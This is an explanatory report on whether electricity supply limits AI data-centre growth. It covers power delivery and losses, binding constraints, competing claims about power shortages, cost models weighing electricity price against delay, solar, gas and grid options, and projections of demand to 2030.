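# Electricity supply as a limit on AI data centres

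## What it means for electricity to limit AI computing

A data centre is a building or campus that houses computers and supplies them with electricity, cooling and network links. Companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI) in data centres full of accelerators, which are chips built for the calculations AI needs. These are usually graphics processing units (GPUs). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *AI energy use* that the world's AI data centres had a combined power capacity of about 30 gigawatts (GW) in late 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

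Many people who build or study AI data centres think that electricity now limits how fast AI computing can grow. In *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Maryam Cope calls power "the significant binding constraint on AI progress". In December 2025, Epoch AI argued that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. The disagreement is partly about facts, but it also arises because people use the word "power" for several different shortages, which take some engineering and economics to tell apart.

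### From the power plant to the chip

In a gas-fired power plant, a turbine spins a generator to produce electricity. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) models plants for American sites that generate at 13 to 19 kilovolts. A transformer raises the voltage before the electricity travels far. A wire loses energy as heat in proportion to the square of the current, and a higher voltage delivers the same power with less current, so ten times the voltage means a hundredth of the loss. Transmission lines therefore run at up to hundreds of kilovolts. Near the data centre, a substation, which is a yard of transformers and switches, lowers the voltage again. A conventional campus distributes electricity at 34.5 kilovolts and lowers it to 480 volts in the computer hall. Power supplies in each rack (the cabinet that holds the computers)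 convert it from alternating to direct current, and small regulators beside the chips reduce it to less than a volt.

Each conversion wastes some electricity. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss at 2–3% in the site's own distribution, 2–4% in the uninterruptible power supply, 4–6% in the rack's power supplies and 8–12% in the regulators on the circuit boards. Compounded, these losses leave between 77% and 85% of the electricity for the chips, before accounting for cooling.

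An uninterruptible power supply stores energy, usually in batteries, and can release it immediately. It keeps the computers running when the grid fails, until standby generators, typically diesel, have started. On 10 July 2024, a fault on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia triggered these systems at many data centres at once, and about 1.5 GW of demand switched from the grid to backup power. Suddenly losing that much demand can unbalance a grid almost as badly as losing a power plant, which is one reason grid operators want to study large users before connecting them.

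Because a chip stores no energy and moves nothing, nearly all the electricity it uses turns into heat, and the cooling system that removes this heat needs electricity too. In cold regions, outside air provides most of the cooling. In hot and humid regions, operators run mechanical chillers, which use much more electricity. The heat from each rack has risen quickly. Mughees and colleagues report that a rack of Nvidia's recent Vera Rubin NVL72 system consumes 190 to 230 kilowatts (kW). In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, compares the heat from one rack in an AI data centre to that of 30 domestic gas boilers. Epoch AI estimates that GPUs use only about 40% of the power in an AI data centre. The rest goes to other processors, memory, networking, conversion losses and cooling.

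Each line, transformer and substation on this path has a rating, which is the most power it can safely carry. The lowest rating between the plant and the chip sets the most the site can draw. The 2026 paper *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* says that grid connections, transformers and transmission lines often determine how large a facility can be before anyone installs a computer. A surplus of power plants elsewhere in the state does not raise this limit. Mughees and colleagues note that a region rich in energy may have little spare firm power, meaning supply that a user can count on at any hour, at the point where a campus wants to connect.

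### Megawatts, megawatt-hours and a cluster of 100,000 GPUs

Power is the rate at which energy is used, and engineers measure it in watts, kilowatts, megawatts (MW) and gigawatts. Energy is the total used over a period, so power relates to energy as speed relates to distance. A machine that draws 1 MW for an hour uses one megawatt-hour (MWh), and a million megawatt-hours make a terawatt-hour (TWh). Fuel use and most of an electricity bill depend on the megawatt-hours, while the size of every wire and transformer depends on the most power it will ever carry at once.

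Newkirk and colleagues give figures for converting a number of chips into megawatts. Their unit is a node, a computer with eight GPUs of the class of Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. Including memory and internal connections, a node draws 7.3 kW on average during AI training and 8.5 kW at most. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs has 12,500 nodes, which need about 106 MW at peak. Newkirk and colleagues add the overhead for cooling and electrical losses in nearly the worst hours of the year, and then a margin of 5%. This gives a design load, the highest draw that the site's electrical supply must be able to meet, of roughly 131 MW. These figures imply that, before the margin, total power is about 1.17 times computing power, a ratio that engineers call power usage effectiveness (PUE). The ratio varies with climate, and so does the design load.

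On average the computers draw much less, at 7.3 kW per node or 91 MW in total, but the owner still has to secure the full 131 MW. Over a year of continuous training they use about 0.8 TWh, again without cooling. The gap between average and peak is hard to avoid in training because thousands of GPUs work in step. When they pause together to exchange results or save their progress, a facility's power can fall within seconds towards an idle level of 20–25% and then climb back just as fast. Equipment that can carry only the average would fail as the power rose again, so part of the capacity a site reserves must go unused much of the time.

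Worldwide totals show the same gap between capacity and average use. According to the IEA, data centres of every kind used 485 TWh in 2025, an average of 55 GW. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, an article on the agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, gives their total capacity as 120 GW. The two figures date from different times, but growth in between cannot account for a factor of two. The IEA observes that operators often ask for a bigger grid connection than they need at first, then fill the halls with servers over the following years.

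The 131 MW figure applies to one generation of chips. An NVL72 rack holds 72 newer GPUs and draws 190 to 230 kW, or about 2.6 to 3.2 kW per GPU, compared with 1.1 kW per GPU in the H100 node. The 106 MW that supplies 100,000 H100s would supply roughly 33,000 to 40,000 of the newer GPUs, though each of these does far more calculation. Megawatts are therefore a poor measure of computing capacity unless the type of chip is also known.

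### When a limit binds

A company that wants more AI computing needs chips, buildings with power and cooling, and money to pay for both. It can run no more accelerators than the scarcest of the three allows:

accelerators running = the smallest of (chips delivered), (powered capacity ÷ 1.31 kW), (money ÷ cost per accelerator)

Suppose a company can buy 150,000 chips this year, can raise $9 billion, and has one site with 131 MW, and that each accelerator costs $50,000 including its share of the building. (All these numbers except the 131 MW are invented.) The company could get enough chips for 150,000 accelerators and enough money for 180,000, but its site has enough power for only 100,000 at 1.31 kW each, which is the design load of the H100 cluster divided by its 100,000 GPUs. Powered capacity is the binding constraint, meaning the limit whose relaxation would let the company run more accelerators.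 Another megawatt would let it run 763 more, whereas another 10,000 chips would go unused.

That value lasts only until the company has obtained about 66 MW more. All 150,000 chips are then running, and any further megawatt is worth nothing to the company until more chips arrive. Economists call the gain from one extra unit of a limited resource its shadow price, which is zero when the limit does not bind. The table shows the same company in a region with a larger connection, and then two years later, when chips have become easier to buy.

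| Case | Chips allow | Powered sites allow | Money allows | Accelerators running | Binding constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First region, this year | 150,000 | 100,000 (131 MW) | 180,000 | 100,000 | Power |
| Second region, this year | 150,000 | 200,000 (262 MW) | 180,000 | 150,000 | Chips |
| First region, two years later | 300,000 | 200,000 (262 MW) | 180,000 | 180,000 | Money |

In practice, the limits in these columns affect one another. Spending money on power plants next to the site can shorten the wait for the grid. A more efficient chip eases a power limit because it does more computing with the same megawatts. Cope builds on this to argue that where power is scarce, AI capability grows with the available power multiplied by the efficiency of the whole system.

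Whether electricity limits AI computing depends on place and time. The time from planning a data centre to connecting it ranges from two years in Mumbai and two and a half in Dallas to ten in Amsterdam and Tokyo, according to *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026). *Photons = Tokens* (2026) calculates that hardware was the limit in 2024, when American electricity could have supported about 44,500 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) per person per day and observed output was about 125. This comparison uses national energy, so it cannot show whether particular companies had chips waiting for a powered building. Chip production was clearly under pressure in 2025, when Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took about 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and about 90% of its advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory. These figures come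 from *Measured from the feed* (2026), a paper on AI video.

By October 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was saying that the bottleneck had moved from chip wafers to packaging, memory and optical links, and that power was "increasingly" a bottleneck too. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX is building AI data centres, said that power, cooling and infrastructure held back deployment more than chips did. Asianet Newsable's *BE, VRT, VST And Other Power Stocks Rally* reports both men's remarks. Chips were still scarce, however: Epoch AI's *Our latest work* for November 2026 reports that demand for them still exceeds supply, and the IEA expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory and packaging as bottlenecks to building data centres.

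Several things can be scarce across an industry at once, because one company may have chips but no powered site while another has an empty data hall and no chips to fill it. The Bloomberg columnist Chris Bryant, cited in The Week's press digest *Data centers*, warns that AI companies could end up "with too many chips and not enough operable server farms". Others may be limited by money. The IEA judges that data-centre investment has outgrown company balance sheets and depends on capital markets. In August 2026 Epoch AI asked in its *Gradient Updates* newsletter whether financing would be the bottleneck, using the AI company Anthropic as its case.

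Whether electricity limits AI computing also depends on whose computing is meant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that energy will probably not stop computing for AI training from growing before the end of the decade. It projects that the largest training runs will need 4 to 16 GW in 2030 and expects supply to suffice for runs of about 10 GW. A leading company might well secure that much power for one run while smaller companies, or the industry as a whole, remained short.

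### Four claims about power

Calling power the bottleneck can mean that a country generates too little energy, that it has too little firm power when demand is highest, that new sites wait too long for a grid connection, or that electricity costs too much.

The claim that AI has too little energy concerns the total electricity generated, measured in terawatt-hours (TWh). Among prominent figures, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, comes closest to making it. He told the US Congress that the abundance of energy would limit the abundance of AI, but he was talking about the long run and gave no quantity. For the next few years, American totals give the claim little support. The country generated 4,178 TWh in 2023, and *Photons = Tokens* uses a projection of 326 TWh for AI in 2028, about 8% of that. Warnings of a shortage often rest on growth rates. Arshad (2026), in *A ‘mismatch in timing’*,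 reports estimates by the insurance broker Howden that data-centre demand is growing 19% a year and the grid 2%. But the 19% applies to a small base. Liu (2026), in *综述丨美国人工智能建设遭遇电力瓶颈*, a report for China's state news agency Xinhua, cites Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory for a data-centre share of about 4.4% of US consumption in 2023. Growth of 19% on that share adds 0.8% to national demand, which a grid growing at 2% could absorb. The laboratory thinks the share could reach 11.8% in 2030. At that size, the same growth rate would add 2.2% a year, more than the grid's 2% growth even without any new demand from homes, vehicles and factories, so the claim could become true later even if it is false now.

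The claim that there is too little firm power is about megawatts at particular hours, such as a hot August afternoon. The head of PJM, which runs the largest American grid, makes this claim, saying "We need capacity – a lot of capacity." *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, a June 2026 article by Chris Gillett in Works in Progress, quotes him and cites a forecast by ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, that it will not have enough power to meet demand in the summer of 2028. Liu reports an estimate by the bank Morgan Stanley that American data centres will be 70 GW short by 2028, or 33 GW after counting the gas turbines, fuel cells and nuclear plants that developers plan to build for themselves. Even 70 GW is small next to total US generating capacity of some 1,250 GW, but much of that capacity already has customers at the peak hour.

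At other hours, much of the capacity stands idle. Gillett writes that 42% of ERCOT's capacity went unused half the time in 2024. *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out*, a Council on Foreign Relations article, presents a Duke University study's argument that the existing American system can already power very large additions of data centres. Song and colleagues cite an estimate that there is room for 76 GW of new demand if the new users accept curtailment of 0.25%. Someone who accepts this argument can deny that there is an energy shortage and still agree that peak capacity is short.

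Gillett holds the third claim and denies the first. He argues that America has enough electricity, and that the constraint is the process of connecting data centres, and the power plants to supply them, to the grid. Before either can connect, the grid operator has to study the effect on its network and often has to build new infrastructure. Anthropic took a similar position in July 2025, when it blamed "lengthy, patchwork regulatory processes" for delays of years to data centres, power plants and transmission lines. Song and colleagues give timescales that fit this view, with 18 to 36 months to build a data centre and 5 to 10 years for the work on the grid. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) similarly observes that a region can lack the infrastructure to deliver electricity that the country as a whole has available.

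Slow connections and a shortage at peak are hard to separate, because power plants wait for connections too. Some of PJM's missing capacity consists of plants that are not yet connected. Connecting data centres faster without also connecting plants faster would worsen the shortage at peak. Gillett proposes letting new plants start before grid upgrades are complete if they agree to switch off at peak times. This would add energy, but he acknowledges that such plants would contribute nothing to reliability when the system is under stress.

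Nobody prominent seems to argue that electricity is too expensive, although Cope lists cheap power, quick connection and reliable supply among the current constraints on AI. Buyers act as though price matters little. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* (2025) describes speed to power, the time until a site can draw its electricity, as the central principle of data-centre investment. In Newkirk and colleagues' model, speed of deployment outweighs the unit price of energy in the choice of supply. Liu reports Huang's estimate that opening a 1 GW data centre a quarter late loses about $10 billion in revenue. The electricity for that quarter would cost about $150 million at full draw and 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price *Photons = Tokens* uses for American industry. Huang sells the chips for such data centres and has reason to put the loss high, but a tenth of his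 figure would still be more than six times the cost of the electricity.

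## Cost models: the price of power against the price of waiting

Huang sells chips, so his estimate that a quarter's delay costs $10 billion needs an independent check. Epoch AI has worked out what a large AI data centre costs to own and run, and electricity is a small part of the total. Newkirk and colleagues have estimated what waiting for power costs a company, and used that to compare four ways of supplying a site.

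### What a gigawatt costs

Epoch AI models a US data centre with 1 GW of computing equipment, owned and run by a hyperscaler, one of the few companies (including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft) with very large fleets of data centres. The site is full of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks, the generation before Vera Rubin, and takes all its electricity from the grid. In the model, the data centre costs about $8.5 billion a year.

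Most of that sum repays money that the company spent before the site opened. Epoch AI converts each purchase into a yearly cost by multiplying its price by a capital recovery factor, the annual payment needed to repay one dollar with interest over the life of the asset. The factor is 0.24 for servers and networking, so servers bought for $1 billion cost $240 million a year. Buildings last longer and have a factor of 0.13. The yearly cost also includes maintenance, staff, taxes, water and electricity.

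Epoch AI's model assumes 1 GW of equipment running at 71% of capacity on average, with cooling and losses adding 14% to its electricity use. That comes to 7.1 TWh a year. Epoch AI uses a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, an average of what industry paid in each state in 2024, weighted towards the states with the most data-centre projects. The electricity bill is then about $590 million, or 7% of the annual cost.

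| Assumptions | Annual cost of 1 GW | Electricity | Electricity's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's base case | $8.5 billion | $0.59 billion | 7% |
| Computing equipment lasts 3 years | $13 billion | $0.59 billion | 5% |
| Computing equipment lasts 7 years | $7 billion | $0.59 billion | 8% |
| Base case with the electricity price tripled | $9.7 billion | $1.77 billion | 18% |

The useful life of a server affects total cost far more than the price of power does. Shortening it from seven years to three adds $6 billion a year, ten times the electricity bill, while tripling the price of electricity adds 14% to the total. Nobody yet knows how long these machines will be worth running.

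Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates an up-front cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is for computing hardware and $14 billion is for everything else, including land, buildings and electrical equipment. Applying the capital recovery factors to these sums gives about $9 billion a year before running costs, slightly more than the total annual cost in the other model. Electricity is 6% or 7% of the cost under either estimate.

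An electricity bill does not include the equipment that delivers the electricity. The brokerage Bernstein estimates that generators and turbines make up about 6% of capital cost, transformers 5% and uninterruptible power supplies 4% (*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost?*, Investing.com). Its figures imply a total of $30–35 billion per gigawatt, so this equipment costs around $5 billion. Annualised at the factor for buildings, that is about $650 million a year, a little more than the electricity. Together, the equipment and the electricity make up roughly 15% of the annual cost of an AI data centre, and chips and networking make up most of the rest.

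### Pricing the wait

A data centre with no electricity earns nothing. Newkirk and colleagues measure the loss by what the chips would have fetched on the rental market:

value of lost compute in a year = idle GPU-hours in that year × rental price per GPU-hour

They use $2.40 per hour, a May 2025 index price for renting an Nvidia H100. They justify using a market price by arguing that a company able to rent out its GPUs at that price would be foolish to keep them for work worth less, so the hours it keeps must be worth at least $2.40 each to it. Those hours may be worth much more to a company training a leading model.

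A cluster of 100,000 GPUs has 876 million GPU-hours in a year, so a year's delay forgoes about $2.1 billion. Running the cluster for a year at its full design load of 131 MW would use 1.15 TWh, which costs $92 million at an illustrative 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Newkirk and colleagues calculate that a solar and battery plant in West Texas, with no grid connection, could supply such a site for 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $310 million for the year. At the cluster's average draw of 104 MW (91 MW of computing plus 14% for overhead, Epoch AI's figure), the two bills fall to $73 million and $246 million. A month's delay forgoes $175 million, which would buy more than two years of the cheaper electricity at that average draw.

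This comparison understates the importance of the price of power, because the delay happens once but the company pays the higher price for as long as the site runs. At average draw, the 19-cent difference between the two prices costs $173 million a year. Over 25 years, discounted at the 7% a year that Newkirk and colleagues use, that is worth about $2 billion today. A company that commits to the more expensive supply for the life of the site therefore has to start about a year earlier to come out ahead.

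Newkirk and colleagues put the whole trade-off into one number. The levelized cost of a power source is its lifetime cost divided by the electricity it delivers, with later years discounted. They add the value of lost compute to the costs:

speed-adjusted levelized cost = Σ [(C + O + V) ÷ (1 + r)^(t + 0.5)] ÷ Σ [E ÷ (1 + r)^(t + 0.5)]

Here C is the capital spent in year t, O the running cost, V the value of lost compute, E the electricity delivered and r the discount rate. The extra half-year in the exponent discounts each year's costs as if they fell mid-year. A slow supply raises the numerator, because V accumulates while the site waits, and lowers the denominator, because E starts late.

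The researchers compare four ways to supply a data centre with power. Two are on-site solar farms with batteries and no grid connection, one using alternating current and the other direct current. Both take two years to permit and build, a figure the researchers checked with people in the industry, one of whom gave a range of 16 to 24 months. The third is an off-grid gas plant with diesel generators as backup. It takes about four years, with three spent waiting for turbines and one finishing the construction that cannot start until they arrive. In a faster case, it takes three years in total. The fourth, a grid connection, takes two and a half to five years, depending on the region.

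The table applies their formula to the cluster of 100,000 GPUs, with an average draw of 104 MW and an illustrative grid price of 8 cents.

| Supply | Wait | Cost of energy per kWh | Lost compute per kWh | Speed-adjusted cost per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and batteries, West Texas | 2 years | 27 cents | 41 cents | 68 cents |
| Grid | 2.5 years | 8 cents | 52 cents | 60 cents |
| Grid | 3 years | 8 cents | 65 cents | 73 cents |
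| Grid | 5 years | 8 cents | 120 cents | 128 cents |

Each further year of waiting adds about 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, three times the price of the grid electricity. Electricity from the solar farm costs more than three times as much as grid electricity, but once the cost of waiting is included, the solar farm is cheaper than a grid connection that takes three years, though not one that takes two and a half.

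### Solar in most places, on the model's terms

Newkirk and colleagues ran the full calculation at 4,317 points spread evenly over the continental United States, each time for 100,000 GPUs that must have power in 99% of hours. If only the cost of energy is counted, the grid is generally cheapest, and gas beats solar for large sites in most places. When the value of lost compute is included, solar on direct current is the cheapest of the four options in about 85% of locations and the grid in the remaining 15%, while gas is almost never cheapest. If gas plants can start after three years, solar is cheapest in only about 55% of locations and gas in 35%, mostly in the Midwest, Appalachia and the Pacific Northwest.

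Solar panels produce direct current, batteries store it and chips run on it. A site that uses direct current throughout needs no inverters, the machines that convert it to alternating current, and so needs fewer panels and batteries for the same load. This cuts the cost of power by 18% on average. In West Texas, power from the same solar farm costs 27 cents per kilowatt-hour with direct current and 33 cents with alternating current.

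Solar's cost varies widely from place to place, and depends more on the worst run of cloudy days, which the batteries have to last through, than on the amount of sun in a year. Newkirk and colleagues compare a dry site in Colorado with a foggy one in northern California that gets nearly the same annual sunshine. Solar power costs 21 cents at the Colorado site and 61 cents at the California one. Their design for 50,000 GPUs in sunny southern California, with a design load of 65 MW, has 447 MW of panels, almost seven times the load.

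Grid power is competitive where it is both cheap and quick to connect. In East Texas and Georgia, industrial electricity costs less than 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and the assumed wait is three years; Maine has the shortest wait in the country. Few places favour gas over the grid, because gas plants usually set the wholesale price of electricity, so places with cheap gas tend to have cheap grid power too.

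A price for lost computing can also be used to decide how reliable a supply should be. Raising the share of hours with power from 90% to 99% saves computing worth about 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the extra panels and batteries cost less than that in every climate zone tested except Seattle's. Going to 99.9% is not worth the money in any of the zones. Data-centre operators traditionally insist on far higher reliability than this, so the result calls into question how they specify their sites.

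Newkirk and colleagues also calculated how much an hour of GPU time must be worth before a company should prefer solar to the grid. This threshold is below $1 in the sunniest regions and above $4 in some cloudy ones. The median is $1.61, below the rental price of $2.40.

### How far to trust the result

That margin is thinner than it looks, because a company that has not yet bought its chips can put off buying them, and waiting then costs it only the rent minus the cost of earning it. In the earlier version of Epoch AI's cost model, which assumed H100 servers, that cost was $10.8 million a year per megawatt of computing equipment. An H100 with its share of the server takes up to 1.06 kW, so it costs about $1.30 an hour to own and run, which leaves a profit of roughly $1.10. This rough figure is well below the median of $1.61. If it is the right measure of what a company loses, solar beats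 the grid in fewer than half of the locations. The forgone profit for 100,000 GPUs would still be about $950 million a year, ten times the electricity bill at 8 cents. Delay therefore remains much more expensive than electricity, but the case for paying three times as much for power to avoid it is weaker.

Lost rent is a better measure for a company that already owns the chips, since it has spent the money whether they run or not. The formula counts idle GPU-hours from the start of the project, but Newkirk and colleagues say they chose that date for convenience and don't assume the company already owns the chips by then. All the options share the idle time before the fastest one is ready, so including it has almost no effect on their ranking.

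However, the ranking can change depending on when the chips arrive. If they arrive three years into the project, a solar farm that is ready after two years has nothing to power for a year, so being ready earlier gives it no advantage over a grid connection that takes three. This is the case from the opening section in which chips are the limit and another megawatt is worth nothing. It is realistic for companies without a firm delivery date, because chips are still scarce. Newkirk and colleagues advise companies that know their delivery dates to count the wait for power from those dates.

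The build times are as doubtful as the price of a GPU-hour. No good data exist on how long large users wait for a grid connection, so the model uses each region's median wait for power plants that entered service between 2018 and 2023. That median leaves out abandoned projects, and most of the period came before the surge in demand from AI. A new data centre may also face a quite different process. Song and colleagues estimate a wait of two and a half years for Dallas, close to the three years the model assumes for East Texas, but the table shows that a difference of half a year can reverse the ranking.

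For gas, Newkirk and colleagues assume a three-year wait for every type of turbine. They cite quoted waits of four to seven years, which would make gas look even worse. However, Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025) gives 18 to 24 months from order to operation for some small turbines. Cutting the assumed wait for gas by one year made it the better option on a third of the map. Cutting it by two years would let gas start as early as solar and produce cheaper energy for most large sites. Builders also seem to favour gas. Epoch AI names two large campuses that rely on it, OpenAI's in Abilene and Meta's Hyperion, and in December 2025 it knew of no plan for a gigawatt-scale site powered mainly by solar.

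Other assumptions favour the grid. Newkirk and colleagues charge a grid-connected site the ordinary industrial price and nothing for the substations, transformers and lines it may need, so their estimate of its cost is a lower bound. However, nobody has yet shown that an entire direct-current site of 100 MW or more works as designed, some of the protective equipment is not yet on sale, and the model assumes that a company can acquire thousands of acres without delay. The 85% is also a share of locations on a map, not of the data centres that companies want to build, so an empty stretch of Nevada counts as much as Northern Virginia.

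A year without power costs several times as much as a year of expensive electricity, whether an hour of GPU time is worth $1.10 or $2.40 and whether the plant burns gas or uses solar panels.

### Can money buy a way round the shortage?

If so, a company short of power should be willing to pay almost anything to get it sooner. Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that such a shortage therefore cannot last, in reply to the common claim that America's difficulty in building power plants will hold back its AI industry. Chips in a leading data centre cost roughly ten times as much as power, so even if the price of power tripled, power would still cost much less than computing. Companies willing to pay for the chips will also pay a premium for electricity, which will bring out supplies that are too expensive for other buyers. Epoch AI concludes that power will probably add months, not years, to the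 time it takes to build data centres.

The rental price indicates how large the premium could be. At an average draw of 104 MW for 100,000 GPUs, each GPU accounts for about 1.04 kWh an hour and earns $2.40, or $2.31 per kilowatt-hour. If the site has no other running costs, an owner who has already paid for the chips would earn more by running them than by switching them off at any electricity price below $2.31. An owner who still has to cover the cost of the chips and the building could pay a little over $1 per kilowatt-hour. Both prices are far above the 27 cents for power from the solar farm in West Texas, and grid power costs even less.

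Epoch AI also attributes the slow growth of American electricity supply to slow growth in demand, whereas the usual explanation is that regulation has made it impossible to build. Real electricity prices have hardly moved in twenty years, as one would expect if customers did not want much more power. A country that has not tried to expand supply for decades may have cheap ways to do so that nobody has had a reason to use.

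To see whether those options are large enough, Epoch AI assumes that American AI data centres will need 100 GW by 2030, which it regards as aggressive. Two of the largest turbine makers plan to build more than 200 GW of gas turbines by then. If the United States took the same share of these turbines as it did of the companies' revenue, between a fifth and two fifths, it would get 40 to 80 GW for every kind of customer. Grid planners count on about 80% of gas capacity at peak hours, which leaves 32 to 64 GW. Solar farms built at the 2024 rate would add 200 GW over five years, but Epoch AI cuts this to 40 GW because the sun does not always shine. The remainder would have to come from data centres reducing their draw at peak hours, for which Epoch AI cites the estimate of 76 GW mentioned earlier.

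These add up to enough power, with some to spare, provided that AI companies get most of it. Epoch AI acknowledges that it does not know what share of turbine orders is for AI, calls large off-grid solar plants speculative, and doubts that anyone can predict how flexible demand would work on the scale of 100 GW. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* had already treated the growth of AI training as depending on whether companies would spend hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch AI's confidence about power in the later essay likewise depends on companies' willingness to spend.

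### When a high price does not bring supply

An input can limit a data centre even if it is a small share of the cost. A transformer may cost a thousandth as much as the data centre it serves, but the data centre cannot run without it. A small share can also worsen a shortage, because buyers hardly reduce their demand as the input's price rises. If supply cannot grow quickly, the price then has to rise very high before the market balances. Epoch AI's argument therefore also depends on the premise that more money brings more electricity soon enough to matter.

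Crosier, Onghai and Sircar (2026), in *AI for AI*, give reasons to doubt it. Power plants are expensive, slow to build and can't be undone, and the developer does not know how many data centres will open. Demand also grows unevenly. In their model of Texas, about 26 data centres open each year with an average demand of 0.225 GW each, but a few are many times bigger, so a developer can find either a glut or a shortage of power when the plant is ready.

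Developers also risk reducing their own revenue, because each new plant lowers the market price, including the price their other plants receive. Crosier and colleagues call this cannibalization, and they show that a developer who maximises revenue may rationally stop building while demand is still growing. Solar power in Texas has had a similar effect on prices. According to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in*, peak solar output on the ERCOT grid rose from 4 GW in December 2020 to 29.8 GW in September 2025, while the value of electricity at 1 p.m. fell from 93% to 39% of its value in the most expensive hour. The increase of over 25 GW in less than five years also shows that supply can respond strongly to price. But the new supply came at midday, and more midday power is worth little to a data centre that runs all night unless batteries can store it.

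Recent evidence from PJM is less encouraging. Crosier and colleagues report that its forecast of demand for 2028–29 rose by about 2 GW, largely because of data centres, while its July 2026 auction, which pays plants to be available that year, attracted only about 525 MW of new resources. High prices have therefore not yet brought enough new plants to keep up, though one auction cannot show that supply will never respond, particularly when manufacturers have sold their turbines years ahead.

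One result of their model also supports Epoch AI, at least from an AI company's point of view. They start with 63 GW of supply in Texas at $30 per MWh, of which data centres use 8 GW and other customers 55 GW, and let data-centre demand grow by 6 GW a year. If nobody builds new supply, the price doubles over ten years and data centres keep expanding by taking electricity from other customers. They assume that data centres would leave the market altogether at $150 per MWh, or 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. This is a small fraction of what an H100 earns, though a company might well leave Texas then and build in another state. With a higher limit, data centres would push out other customers even faster.

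But the model treats Texas as a single market in which the highest bidder gets the electricity, with no transmission limits or peak hours. A data centre first needs a grid connection, and grid operators do not sell places in the queue to the highest bidder. Paying more for electricity does not speed up the engineering studies either. It is also not clear that regulators would let an AI company outbid hospitals for power if that caused blackouts.

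On-site generation, meaning power plants that a company builds at the data centre for its own use, avoids both obstacles. The owner needs no place in the queue. Cannibalization, in which new plants depress the market price, discourages developers who make their living by selling power, but it matters much less to a hyperscaler, which buys electricity and gains a year of computing. On-site generation seems to be the best answer to Crosier and colleagues, and it is the case that Newkirk and colleagues modelled.

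Paying more to get power sooner works better for one company than for all of them together. A company can buy a turbine slot from a utility or a factory, as Epoch AI suggests, and get its data centre running sooner. But the turbine maker builds no extra turbines, and the utility's customers wait longer. Total supply grows only with more equipment factories, more electricians and quicker permits, and firms add factories and workers when they expect demand to last. Epoch AI suspects that companies have so far spent cautiously on power because future demand is uncertain.

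## Projections of data-centre electricity demand and how earlier ones fared

A company deciding whether to build a turbine factory or a power plant needs to know how much electricity data centres will use in 2030. Forecasters estimate this by counting the chips that manufacturers ship, extrapolating the growth of AI training, or adding up the data centres that companies have announced. Their estimates differ by a factor of two or more, partly because they disagree about how much electricity AI already uses.

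### Counting chips

Forecasters can estimate how much power AI chips need by multiplying the number of chips by the power each one needs. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) produced with Epoch AI, calculates that the world's stock of Nvidia and Google AI chips needed about 6 GW in mid-2024. Those chips had the computing power of about 4 million H100s, and the calculation assumes 1.5 kW of data-centre capacity per H100 equivalent.

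A projection from such a count uses two growth rates. The computing power of Nvidia's installed chips was growing 2.3-fold a year and their computing per watt 1.4-fold, so the electric power they needed was growing by a factor of 2.3 ÷ 1.4, or about 1.64, a year. EPRI takes 10 GW as the world total for AI in 2025, and five years of growth at that rate gives about 120 GW in 2030. EPRI assigns half of this to the United States.

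The IEA also counts servers, but takes its future numbers from the computer industry's five-year shipment projections. In April 2026 it expected yearly shipments of accelerators to reach 2.2 times their 2025 level by 2030. Manufacturers would then be adding about 20 GW of AI servers a year, excluding cooling. Counting servers is useful because they use most of the electricity and come from few factories, but forecasters still have to assume how heavily servers are used and when their owners will retire them.

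A projection of this kind also depends heavily on its starting figure, and EPRI's 10 GW looks too low. Epoch AI's later estimate for late 2025, quoted in the opening section, is 30 GW. The IEA expects data centres that specialise in AI to use about 465 TWh in 2030, a little over three times as much as in 2025, which implies roughly 150 TWh in 2025. Even at full power all year, 10 GW would use only 88 TWh. The IEA's figure covers all the electricity at those sites, including some for ordinary servers, but that probably explains only part of the gap.

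### Extrapolating training runs

The second method starts from the largest AI models. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis began with Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips. At 1.7 kW each, including cooling and other overhead, the chips needed 27 MW. If the growth in training computation continued, the largest training run of 2030 would use 5,000 times as much computation as Llama 3.1 405B did.

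Epoch AI expected the power to grow far less than that. More efficient chips would do four times as much computing per watt, and calculating with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers would double the gain. Runs would also last three times as long, spreading the work over more days:

27 MW × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 6 GW

Small changes in the yearly rates greatly change the projection for 2030. Epoch AI's fourfold gain from chips corresponds to about 28% a year. The IEA puts the past decade's gain for leading chips at 30–40% a year, and six years at 40% would multiply efficiency by 7.5, cutting the projection to about 3 GW. EPRI repeated the calculation in 2025, assuming that efficiency would rise 33–52% a year. It assumed that the length of runs would grow only 10–20% a year, because runs already exceeded 100 days and competition discourages longer ones. It projected that the largest run in 2030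 would need more than 4 GW.

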